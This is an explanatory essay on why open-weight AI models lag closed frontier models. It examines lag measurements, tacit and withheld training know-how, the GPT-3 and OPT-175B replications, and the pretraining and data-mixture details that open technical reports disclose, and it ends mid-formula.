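# Unpublished know-how and concentrated talent at frontier AI labs: do they explain why open-weight models lag?

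## The lag and the kinds of knowledge labs do not publish

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to a prompt. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai release their leading models this way. The strongest models are closed, meaning that their developers, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (the frontier labs), keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface. Since at least 2023, the best open-weight model has usually lagged the best closed one by some months.

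The lag also matters outside the AI industry. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats the lag as time for network defenders to prepare before attackers can download models as capable as today's closed ones.

One explanation for the lag is that a few teams at the frontier labs know things about large training runs, data and post-training that they have not published or could not fully write down. If so, a few hires or leaks could shorten the lag. But hiring people from those teams should change little if the lag comes mostly from something else, such as the frontier labs' larger stock of computing power.

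### How developers make a model, and what a release reveals

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer feeds the model trillions of words of text and adjusts its weights so that it gradually gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The proportions of web pages, code, mathematics and other sources, called the data mixture, shape what the model will be good at. A large run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. It produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

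Later training, called post-training, turns the base model into something people can use. The developer usually trains it to imitate good example answers, then applies reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug or solving an equation, a grader scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Post-training alone can produce a large improvement. Z.ai built GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, on the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as crediting every gain to post-training.

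An open-weight release normally includes the weights, files that describe the model's internal structure, code to run it, a licence, and often a technical report, though these reports vary in how much they disclose. With these, an outsider can run the model, study it and train it further. But nobody can tell from the weights which documents went into pretraining and in what proportions, how the developer set the learning rate, or how many runs failed first. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe that the usual definition of open source AI requires. GLM-5.2 is licensed for anyone to use commercially, but *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists its specific training data and methods as undisclosed.

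Open-weight labs keep secrets too. The lag is between labs that release their model weights and labs that do not, and both groups may be withholding much of how they built their models.

### Measuring the lag in months and in points

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the overall lag of open-weight models had averaged four months since the start of the year. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into a single scale for comparing models over time.

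For each date from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score and found the most recent date on which the best model then available was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days between the two dates. Because benchmark scores are noisy, Epoch randomly redrew its data many times and refitted the index each time. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the redraws. This standard is lenient, and when Epoch instead required the open model's central estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

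Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, shows how much the rule matters. It scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released on 18 November 2025). On central estimates, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release, because Gemini 3 Pro scored higher and came out five months earlier. But the uncertainty interval around Kimi K2.6's score ran from 148.4 to 159.3, so it could also be considered level with a newer model.

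Epoch AI put the average gap at 8 ECI points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lenient rule partly explains why that interval is longer than the four-month lag. The rest of the difference arises because points measure the distance between two models today, while months measure the time since the closed frontier passed the open model's current level. Converting one into the other requires knowing how fast the frontier was moving. Epoch AI estimates that it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. An 8-point gap corresponds to nearly seven months at the faster rate and sixteen months at the slower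 one.

The frontier also moves in jumps. Between closed releases, the lag in months grows daily while the gap in points stays the same. A big closed release immediately widens the gap in points but doesn't change the lag in months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives an example from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with a closed model only 3.4 months older, at a time when the top closed model, Claude Fable 5, had 60.

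Task length is another measure of the gap. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates how many hours of a skilled person's work a task can take before a model fails at it half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that open-weight models lag by 4.4 months. In that fit, the closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can.

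### The closed models of autumn 2026

Epoch's estimate predates several large closed releases. On 1 September 2026, Mozilla put the gap at five ECI points, down from Epoch's average of eight, and said the gap resets with every release cycle. Mozilla was probably right about the resets. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174, above what Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, would have expected from the earlier trend.

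The newest figure that includes Fable 5.2 dates from 3 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index to when the open model's weights were released. The open-weight leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. It scored 337, compared with 368 for Fable 5.2.

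The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. This is weak evidence against the view that the lag is only about resources. Amazon owns far more computing hardware than Moonshot does, but it matters a good deal how much of that hardware Amazon used for Ergo.

For older releases, Raschka gives lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024), 130 for DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) and 95 for Kimi K3. These figures show no steady trend, and the lags of the two late-2026 models differ by more than those of any two of the older three.

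### Whether the lag is shrinking

The research firm SemiAnalysis does see a trend. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argued in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that a benchmark is informative only for the models of its own time. So they split the history of language models into three eras, gave each its own tests, and measured how long an open-weight model took to match that era's first closed model.

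| Era | Closed model that opened it | Open-weight model that matched it | Closing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agentic (long tasks with tools) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

The seventeen months began in March 2023, when OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that each gap closed in about half the time the previous one took. The starting gap also shrank. On a scale where each era's best model scores 100, Llama 2 70B began 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the first DeepSeek-R1 began 12.1 points behind o1.

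Whether the closing time halved depends on which model starts the third era. It roughly halved if that model is Claude Opus 4.5. But GPT-5.2 did better on the same tests, and open-weight labs took six months to match it, about 70% of the previous closing time. Three eras are also very few points for a trend. Closing time differs from the distance to the frontier. When Llama 3.1 405B caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 had already been on sale for sixteen months. For that Llama model, the SemiAnalysis method gives a lag of about seventeen months and Raschka's gives 71 days, because Raschka compares it with the newest closed model it could match.

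Other data series show different trends. Epoch AI's later estimate of a four-month average lag is slightly higher than the three months it estimated in October 2025. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extrapolated the shrinking lag on one index until it reached zero on the date in the title. The same exercise across 18 separate benchmarks showed that the average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. The lag has not vanished, and the evidence that it is shrinking in general is mixed.

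Cloutier and colleagues also offer a version of the know-how explanation. A frontier lab makes a research advance and jumps ahead, then the others work out what the advance was, reproduce it and catch up. "Nothing stays secret forever", they write. On this account, the gap takes roughly as long to close as outsiders take to rediscover or extract what the leader knew.

### Reasons to think the measured lag is too short

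Developers can train models for public benchmarks, because the questions or similar ones are on the internet and a lab can build RL tasks that resemble them. If open-weight labs do this more than frontier labs, public scores will make their models look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI lists this as a limitation of its estimate, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders cannot see. Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's composite score, but the firm's staff prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to the better tools Anthropic has built around the model, and largely to the limits of benchmarks.

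Some tests of particular skills give longer lags. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short cybersecurity tasks. On simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests, and thinks its setup slightly understated what the open models could do. Even so, the lag had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025. By October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the newer GLM-5.3 at the long end of AISI's four-to-seven-month range.

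Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, reports that open-weight models lag by about seven months at reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. On GDPx, a hard benchmark of professional and scientific work that SemiAnalysis launched in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3%. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found that no model from outside OpenAI and Anthropic, including the Chinese open-weight models they list, scored above 10.9%.

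Practice for public tests may not explain the longer lags, because the tests differ in the skills they measure as well as in whether their questions are secret. Even the closed labs are uneven across skills. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 ECI points to 164) but lower on software engineering (164 to 167).

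Using release dates also biases estimates of the lag in know-how. All these measurements count from the day a closed model becomes available to the public, but the lab knew how to train it earlier. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If Anthropic's Mythos model finished in mid-February 2026, as they suppose, 114 days passed before the public got Claude Fable. A three-month lag between releases could then mean a lag of six months or more in know-how, minus any delay between the open-weight lab's own training and release.

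Open-weight models lag by roughly three to four months on broad public benchmarks and six or seven months on some narrower tests. The lag in know-how may be longer than either.

### Withheld, tacit and team knowledge

Know-how here means everything a lab knows about training a model well, written down or not. It comes in at least three forms, which differ in what has to move to another lab for that lab to acquire them.

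Withheld knowledge is know-how that people could write down but keep secret. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have from practice and cannot fully put into instructions. The classic statement of the idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that most people can recognise a face but cannot say how they do it. Team knowledge sits in a group's tools, habits and division of labour, so no single member can take it with them when they leave.

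The best-known study of tacit knowledge in the laboratory is *The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins. In the early 1970s he followed British groups trying to build a TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. Other groups had already built the laser and published on it, but Collins reported that nobody managed to copy it from written sources alone. Every group that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had a working one. Contact with a go-between who had never built one was not enough, and even contact with people who had a working laser did not guarantee success.

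However, some of the knowledge that scientists passed on in person could have been written down but was kept secret. Collins found that scientists who answered a rival's questions truthfully did not always answer them completely. When someone fails to copy the work from the paper alone, an outsider can't tell whether they lack a skill that no paper could convey or a fact deliberately left out of the paper.

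Three examples from model training make the distinction easier to apply. The first is a secret learning-rate setting. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights: if it is too high the run can blow up, and if it is too low the developer wastes computing time. A good schedule for a given model fits on one line. This is withheld knowledge. One email or one departing engineer can transfer it completely, and the original lab still has it afterwards. A rival can also find it without any leak, by running many small experiments, so the secret is worth roughly what the search would cost. (The rule for choosing the rate on a much larger model is worth more, but someone could write that down too.)

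An engineer's sense of when a loss curve looks wrong is tacit knowledge. The loss measures the model's prediction error, and its curve should fall as training goes on, but in practice it wobbles and sometimes spikes. Some spikes fade by themselves, while others mean that the run is failing and the team should go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. An engineer who has watched many runs may be able to tell these apart before being able to explain how. Part of that judgement can be written as a rule, such as an alarm for any rise above a certain size, but the rule will miss cases that the engineer catches. To get the rest, a lab has to hire such an engineer, have its own people work alongside one, or let them watch enough of their own runs fail.

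A well-rehearsed on-call team has another kind of knowledge. Large runs go on day and night, machines break, and somebody has to decide quickly whether to restart. A good team has alerts that fire for the right reasons, agreement about who may stop the run, and members who know which colleague understands the network and which the data. The team can still function if any one member leaves, but a member who joins a rival may find that much of what made the job go smoothly stayed behind. A rival that hires the whole team gets its habits but has to rebuild the tools.

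The boundaries between these kinds of knowledge are loose. When an engineer turns a hunch about loss curves into monitoring software, tacit knowledge becomes a file that the lab can withhold and a departing employee could copy. Training a model may be easier to document than building a laser, because nearly everything in a run passes through code and is logged. This suggests that withheld knowledge may matter more in AI than it did in the laboratories Collins studied. But the logs record what the team did and rarely include its reasons for rejecting the alternatives.

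### What the know-how explanation predicts

If know-how is a main cause of the lag, a team with no one who has done similar work should fail to copy a frontier model, or at least take much longer, even with a good paper and enough computing power. If such a team succeeded, that would be strong evidence against tacit know-how as a main cause. Withheld facts could still be a cause, since the team might have rediscovered them by experiment.

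If a lab lags because it lacks withheld or tacit knowledge, hiring experienced people should close the gap, though the law and their consciences may limit what withheld knowledge they share. Hiring individuals may not close a gap in team knowledge. So if a lab hires famous people and still lags, individual knowledge becomes a less likely explanation, but team knowledge could still account for the lag.

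Losing experienced people should make a lab fall behind only where their knowledge was tacit or belonged to the team. A secret setting stays on the lab's servers after the person who found it leaves. Departures therefore test where a lab's know-how is held better than hires do. If a lab loses many senior people and keeps its position, most of its know-how was probably in code, documents and the colleagues who stayed.

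Finally, followers should take longer to catch up when leading labs stop publishing their methods, other things being equal, because they lose a source of knowledge. SemiAnalysis reports that the time followers take to close the gap has shrunk. That would count against this prediction if labs published less over the same years, unless followers made up for the missing papers through some other channel.

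Open-weight models could lag even if frontier labs kept no secrets. These labs have more computing power and money, US export controls limit the chips that Chinese labs can buy, and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, cannot begin until the stronger model is available.

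## Copying GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The paper listed the model's structure, main training settings and data sources, but OpenAI did not release the weights or the training software. In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of the same size. Outsiders know more about this attempt than about most later ones because OpenAI had published much of its method and Meta published a record of what went wrong.

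Ben Cottier reconstructed the episode in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. Seven count as "GPT-3-like", which roughly means similar to GPT-3 in design and at least as capable. He spent about 500 hours on the project, working from public documents and from interviews or emails with about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. Many of the numbers are estimates, and he warns that their ranges often span a factor of ten.

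### How long the copy took

The headline lag of 23 months, from GPT-3's paper to OPT-175B, depends on generous definitions of "equal" and "open". Cottier counted a copy as equal if its benchmark scores were within 2% of the original's, and OPT-175B barely qualified, scoring about 2% worse on average over 14 benchmarks. Meta gave the full-size weights only to researchers who applied for them. BLOOM, a model of similar strength that anyone could download, came out in July 2022, so the lag is 26 months by this report's definition of open-weight.

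| Cottier's estimates (90% confidence intervals in brackets) | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Compute cost including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from project start to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

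For most of the 23-month lag, Meta was not trying to copy GPT-3 (last row). Cottier dates the finished OPT-175B to January 2022, and Meta made it in less than three months, so work must have started about 17 months after GPT-3's paper. Meta then took four more months to publish the model.

DeepMind moved much faster. It finished Gopher, a model better than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but didn't announce it for another year. Cottier argues that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, but didn't know that a model this large would be so useful, or that making models larger would keep improving them so predictably. OpenAI revealed this by publishing its results.

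### Why the copy was cheaper

Most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run came from better chips. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100. Meta used the A100, which could be up to six times as efficient for this work and rented for a similar price.

Public software helped too. Splitting one model across hundreds of chips is a hard engineering problem, and OpenAI had not released its solution. Nvidia published one in 2021, with code called Megatron-LM. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* describes combining part of Megatron-LM with Meta's own open-source tool for the same problem. Each chip then performed about 147 trillion operations a second, 17% more than Nvidia had reported on similar hardware and nearly half of the chip's theoretical maximum.

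Meta also took most of its training settings from the GPT-3 paper. In *Publication decisions for large language models*, another part of the same study, Cottier estimates that publishing all of a model's settings saves a copier between 1% and 20% of the total compute cost. The central estimate is 8%, or roughly half a million dollars of OPT-175B's $6 million cost. Cottier also guesses that the shortage of open training code delayed Meta by about two weeks. A lab could have withheld this kind of knowledge, but these estimates suggest that having it saves a copier only a modest amount.

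### Why Cottier ranked compute first

Cottier concluded that the main obstacle to copying GPT-3 was access to compute, followed by acquiring the necessary machine learning and engineering expertise. Every team that produced a GPT-3-like model needed roughly $1–10 million for compute. In the average project, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries and about 31 times as much as collecting the raw data. Once the GPT-3 paper was out, nobody needed a major algorithmic discovery to repeat the result.

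The comparison with salaries is the weakest part of this argument, as Cottier partly concedes. Salaries measure what expertise costs a lab that already employs the right people, not how hard those people are to find and attract. There is less evidence about that difficulty. Cottier judged that a core team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion parameters or more, and several of the experts stressed the shortage of engineers who could run training across many machines.

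A simple formula in the study shows how compute and expertise trade off:

total compute cost = Q × p × K × D / U

Q is the number of operations in the final run, and p is the price per operation of a rented chip working at full speed. For GPT-3 on A100s, Q × p comes to about $0.8 million. K is total compute, including experiments and failures, divided by the compute of the final run. U is the fraction of the chips' maximum speed that the team achieves, and D is the fraction of the full rental price that it pays.

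Cottier thought that only a top lab could manage K = 2, U = 0.5 and D = 0.3, with the low D coming from owning the hardware. These values give a total of about $1 million. For a small team with some experience that rented its chips, Cottier used K = 5, U = 0.3 and D = 0.63, which gives about $8.6 million. K and U mostly reflect know-how, and together they make the small team's bill about four times as large. Renting the chips roughly doubles it again. The fourfold figure is only illustrative, because Cottier picked these values to be plausible, and the formula assumes that a team without the right experience eventually succeeds. If the estimate is roughly right, though, a lab in 2022 could have made up for a lack of know-how by spending more, but only if it was rich.

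### What the OPT-175B logbook added

The GPT-3 paper gave the learning rate, but it gave teams trying to copy the model almost no help with what to do when machines broke or the loss started climbing. Meta released its OPT model along with its engineers' logbook of the training run, and *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) summarises the main problems.

The run used 992 A100s and lasted about two months. Hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 hosts, the servers that hold the chips. Zhang and colleagues estimate from the difference between those numbers that the job also restarted automatically at least 70 times. In a manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested for faulty machines, isolated them and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. In *OPT-175B*, Lockwood calculates from the logbook that the job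 was up for only 51.7% to 58.9% of the time.

The loss also diverged, shooting up instead of falling. The team could usually recover by going back to an earlier checkpoint and continuing with a lower learning rate. The hard part was choosing the checkpoint. To save memory, the team stored the weights as 16-bit numbers, which are too coarse to hold very small values. The software therefore multiplied the loss by a scaling factor, adjusted during the run, to keep small corrections from rounding to zero. Zhang and colleagues noticed that divergences tended to coincide with this factor crashing to zero and with a spike in the size of the signals in the model's final layer. So they restarted from points where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the signals shrank.

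They also changed other settings during the run. Gradient clipping caps the size of the correction in any one training step, and lowering that cap from 1.0 to 0.3 early on made training more stable. They tried a simpler optimiser (the algorithm that turns errors into changes to the weights), but progress stalled and they switched back. Resetting the scaling factor helped the run recover from some divergences but not others.

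Most of this was withheld knowledge in the sense used earlier. OpenAI's engineers had presumably met similar problems and could have written down what they did. Meta AI said it hoped the notes and logbook would help newcomers. Once these were public, anyone could learn from them that a diverging run may recover at a lower learning rate, which warning signs to watch, and how many spare machines to plan for.

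Other teams have since added their own records. A talk on sam.onl (2026) sets OPT-175B's restart counts beside those of later models. Meta's Llama 3 405B had 419 failures in 54 days on 16,000 newer chips, and automation handled 99% of the recoveries. On OPT-175B, people had handled about a third of the restarts by hand. By August 2026 the subject was on a public course: Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) covers failures, checkpoints and automatic restarts for supercomputer users who may never have trained a language model. (Current methods for keeping a run stable belong to the next section.)

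Some of the skill is harder to pass on in a logbook. A talk about OPT-175B at @Scale, an engineering conference, covered the limits of using small experiments to guide large runs. A team can record that a setting worked on a small model and failed on a large one, but the next team will have different settings and a different model.

### EleutherAI's smaller model

Meta had already trained conventional models of up to 13 billion parameters before OPT-175B, so that model doesn't show whether beginners could have copied GPT-3. EleutherAI's work comes closer to testing this. The group began in July 2020 as an online chat group that wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open, and most of its early members were software engineers and hobbyists from outside academic machine learning. In February 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model that was then the largest language model anyone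 could download. Training it took about a third of the compute used for GPT-3.

Cottier classed this as a replication attempt that had not succeeded and mainly blamed a shortage of chips, as did the people involved. In VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, EleutherAI co-founder Connor Leahy said the task was "very, very hard, but not impossible" for smart people with "unreasonable amounts of computer hardware". The cloud company CoreWeave had offered EleutherAI free chips for a model of GPT-3's size, but a global shortage delayed them. Sid Black, who did most of the work on the 20-billion-parameter model, told Cottier there was a 40–50% chance that the team had the skill and lacked only the compute. Cottier thought this was overconfident, because the team never attempted the full-size run and would probably have hit unforeseen problems.

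EleutherAI later said it chose to stop competing on model size. By the end of 2022, other groups had released models as large as GPT-3, and researchers no longer depended on EleutherAI for access to such models. Its members turned to studying how the models work, which they say had always been the plan. An earlier lull had less voluntary causes, according to the same account. Several leaders had left for other employers, and it was hard to keep volunteers after teaching them skills that "pay hundreds of thousands of dollars per year". The group did choose to stop, but it did so after the chip shortage and the departures, so its choice doesn't show whether it could have trained a 175-billion-parameter model.

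The group's own history suggests that its know-how was adequate but hard-won. Members spent two weeks on trial and error to get the network between the chips working well. They forgot more than once to clear space for new checkpoints, and the run crashed. They had also practised on several smaller models, one of them with 6 billion parameters. Stella Biderman, another leading contributor, told Cottier that the team had spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had probably been a bit lucky. In this the team resembled Collins's laser builders, who succeeded only after personal contact with people who had already built a working laser.

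### RoseTTAFold, a copy made from an outline

Protein scientists who set out to match DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 in the same years had much less published information to work from than those copying GPT-3. In late 2020, AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, a contest in predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, by a wide margin. DeepMind presented an outline of the method but did not publish the details until July 2021. By then, academics led by David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington had used the outline and their own ideas to build RoseTTAFold, which approached AlphaFold 2's accuracy but did not equal it.

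An outline was therefore enough for an expert group to close most of the accuracy gap with DeepMind in well under a year. Baker's laboratory had worked on protein structure for decades, so its success is weak evidence of what outsiders could have done. The remaining gap may reflect details that DeepMind had not yet disclosed. But the academics also had far less computing power, and we can't tell from the difference in accuracy alone how much each cause contributed.

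### What has changed since 2022

The developers of all nine models in Cottier's study published their model's structure and training settings. Cottier was 70% confident at the time that the leading developers would become more closed, and frontier labs now rarely publish these details. GPT-3 was also simpler to copy because it was a base model, which required only pretraining, whereas today's frontier models also depend on long reinforcement learning runs. A frontier run now costs far more than $12 million, so a follower that waits for one new generation of chips may still be unable to afford it.

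Other changes have made copying easier. A lab today can download several open models far stronger than GPT-3, along with mature training software, whereas Meta in 2021 had no open model even as strong as GPT-3 to study. A lab can also pay for access to the closed model it wants to match and train on its outputs. DeepSeek-R1 appeared about four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, although OpenAI had disclosed much less about how it trained o1 than about how it trained GPT-3.

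## Pretraining runs and data mixtures in the open training reports

When Meta published its OPT-175B logbook in 2022, few such records existed. Several developers now publish long accounts of how they trained far stronger models, so outsiders can see in some detail what pretraining know-how consists of and which parts the labs still withhold.

The Chinese lab DeepSeek publishes a technical report with each major model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) covers a 552-billion-parameter successor that also accepts images as input. Moonshot described its 2.8-trillion-parameter model in *Kimi K3* (2026).

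The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, releases much more. The release described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) included all the training data, code, logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints for its OLMo 2 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (2025) covers the next generation. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a manual for people who want to train their own.

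The DeepSeek and Kimi models use a design called mixture of experts. Most of their layers contain hundreds of small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of them. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, so it processes each token with only about 104 billion of its parameters.

| | *DeepSeek-V4* and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | *Kimi K3* | *Olmo 3* | Hugging Face's playbook |
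|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Layers, dimensions, number of experts | Nearly complete | Complete, with code | Options and how to test them |
| Optimiser | Muon and AdamW, with main settings | Per-Head Muon, with the shape of the schedule | In the training code | How to choose and tune one |
| Stability fixes | Anticipatory Routing, clamping | Quantile Balancing, a new activation function | In the code and logs | How to track down spikes and bugs |
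| Data sources | Broad categories | Corpora not public | Named and downloadable | Public datasets |
| Mixture proportions | None for V4; text to multimodal, 7:1, for V4.1-Flash | None in the launch announcement | Tokens and percentage per source | Those of the company's own small model |

The architecture row matters least to secrecy, because any usable release of weights includes the layout. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), for example, takes the arrangement of K3's 93 layers from the configuration file.

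Tim Rots's *Kimi K3* (2026), an independent implementation written from Moonshot's paper, shows how much of a model can be rebuilt from a published design. Rots's full-size version has 2.778 trillion parameters, against 2.78 trillion in the paper. The paper's main specification table left nine fields open, so Rots had to choose defaults. Rots has trained only a toy version of about 20 million parameters, and does not expect to reproduce K3's scores because Moonshot's training data and in-house tests are not available.

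### Small test runs

Labs usually test an idea on a small model before using it in a run that ties up thousands of chips. In these tests, called ablations, they train the small model, change one thing, train it again and compare the two losses. It takes judgement to decide what to test, how small the model can be, and how large a difference in loss has to be to be meaningful.

Researchers outside the frontier labs can easily check some of what these reports describe. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested several published techniques together in small language models and repeated the runs. Expert layers, the Muon optimiser, hybrid attention and extra normalisation each lowered the average loss. The gains mostly added up, though some small interactions appeared repeatedly. So a lab can learn a lot by testing one change at a time, at least at small scale.

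Hugging Face's training manual devotes several chapters to ablations before it turns to architecture. They cover how to choose a baseline, reduce the risk of each change and estimate the cost. Hugging Face staff wrote the manual partly because they think ordinary technical reports mislead. Those reports show what worked but leave out the loss spikes and late-night debugging. In *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Lewis Tunstall says that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper.

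DeepSeek does mention some dead ends. Its engineers found that training the image encoder on higher-resolution pictures in an early stage gave clear gains, but these contributed little to the final model. Their web crawler also favoured pages with mostly text, so they rebuilt that part of the collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The project must have had many more failures than these two. Someone who worked on it will remember more of them and could help a new employer avoid repeating them.

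### Choosing settings for a model too big to test

Nobody can afford to train a trillion-parameter model ten times to find the best learning rate. Instead, labs train a series of smaller models, fit a curve to the results and extend it. A common form is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. Each small run supplies one value of L for a known N and D. With enough runs, the lab can estimate the constants and predict whether its next batch of chips would do more good in a bigger model or a longer run. Labs fit similar curves for the learning rate and the batch size (the number of tokens per training step).

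Anyone can now use scaling curves that others have published. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 519-billion-parameter model whose developers sized it using published scaling laws for mixture-of-experts models and for vocabulary size, then trained it from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens.

DeepSeek also publishes the settings it chose. The peak learning rate was 0.00027 for V4-Flash, which uses 13 billion parameters per token, and 0.00020 for V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion. For V4.1-Flash, the rate rose to 0.00026 over the first 2,000 steps and stayed there until 28 trillion tokens. It then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of that value by 40 trillion tokens and stayed there until the run ended at 45 trillion. A lab with a similar design could start from these numbers and test only a few values around them.

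The numbers are less useful to a lab with a different design. Judging how much to adjust a curve beyond the range of its data depends partly on experience, and the reports give the final settings without the reasoning behind them.

### What the labs say about their data

DeepSeek trained V4 on more than 32 trillion tokens of mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and other material that it calls high-quality. It says it filtered out mass-produced and templated web text and favoured scientific papers and technical reports among the long documents, but it does not disclose how much of each category it used. For V4.1-Flash it gives one proportion, seven text-only tokens for every multimodal one. If that ratio held throughout the run, about 5.6 trillion of the model's 45 trillion training tokens came from material that included images.

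The Olmo 3 report lists the sources in its 100-billion-token mix for midtraining, a shorter stage after the main pretraining run in which the model sees more carefully chosen data. A collection called Dolmino Math supplies 10.7% of the tokens, and CraneMath, a set of synthetic mathematics problems, supplies 5.63%. A code collection called StackEdu supplies 10 billion tokens from a pool of 21.4 billion, so readers can see how much the team left out. They can also download the data and change the proportions themselves.

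DeepSeek cites better data as one reason for V4.1-Flash's efficiency. Before post-training, V4.1-Flash scored 74.1 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, against 73.5 for V4-Pro, which has about three times as many parameters. But V4-Pro scored much higher on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall (55.2 against 42.3). DeepSeek also changed the architecture and trained for longer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

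Moonshot's claim about K3 has the same problem. Its Kimi team announced that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2 (Kimi, 2026). The team credits structural changes "together with refined training and data recipes". The structural changes are public, but the data recipes may account for anywhere from a small part of the gain to most of it.

### Fitting a rule to proxy runs

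Guessing a good data mixture is hard even for experienced researchers. *OLMoE* (2024) reports that adding Reddit posts and FLAN, a collection of instruction examples, to a mixture that already worked brought no consistent improvement. The researchers wrote that they had no strong intuition as to why, and suggested that future projects might choose mixtures more automatically.

The usual automatic method trains many small proxy models. The lab first divides its data into sources, such as web pages, code and mathematics, and draws perhaps 100 random mixtures of them. It trains one small model on each mixture, keeping everything else the same, and measures each model's loss on several sets of test text. It then fits a formula that predicts the loss from the proportions. One such formula is

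L = c + k × exp(t₁r₁ + t₂r₂ + … + tₙrₙ)

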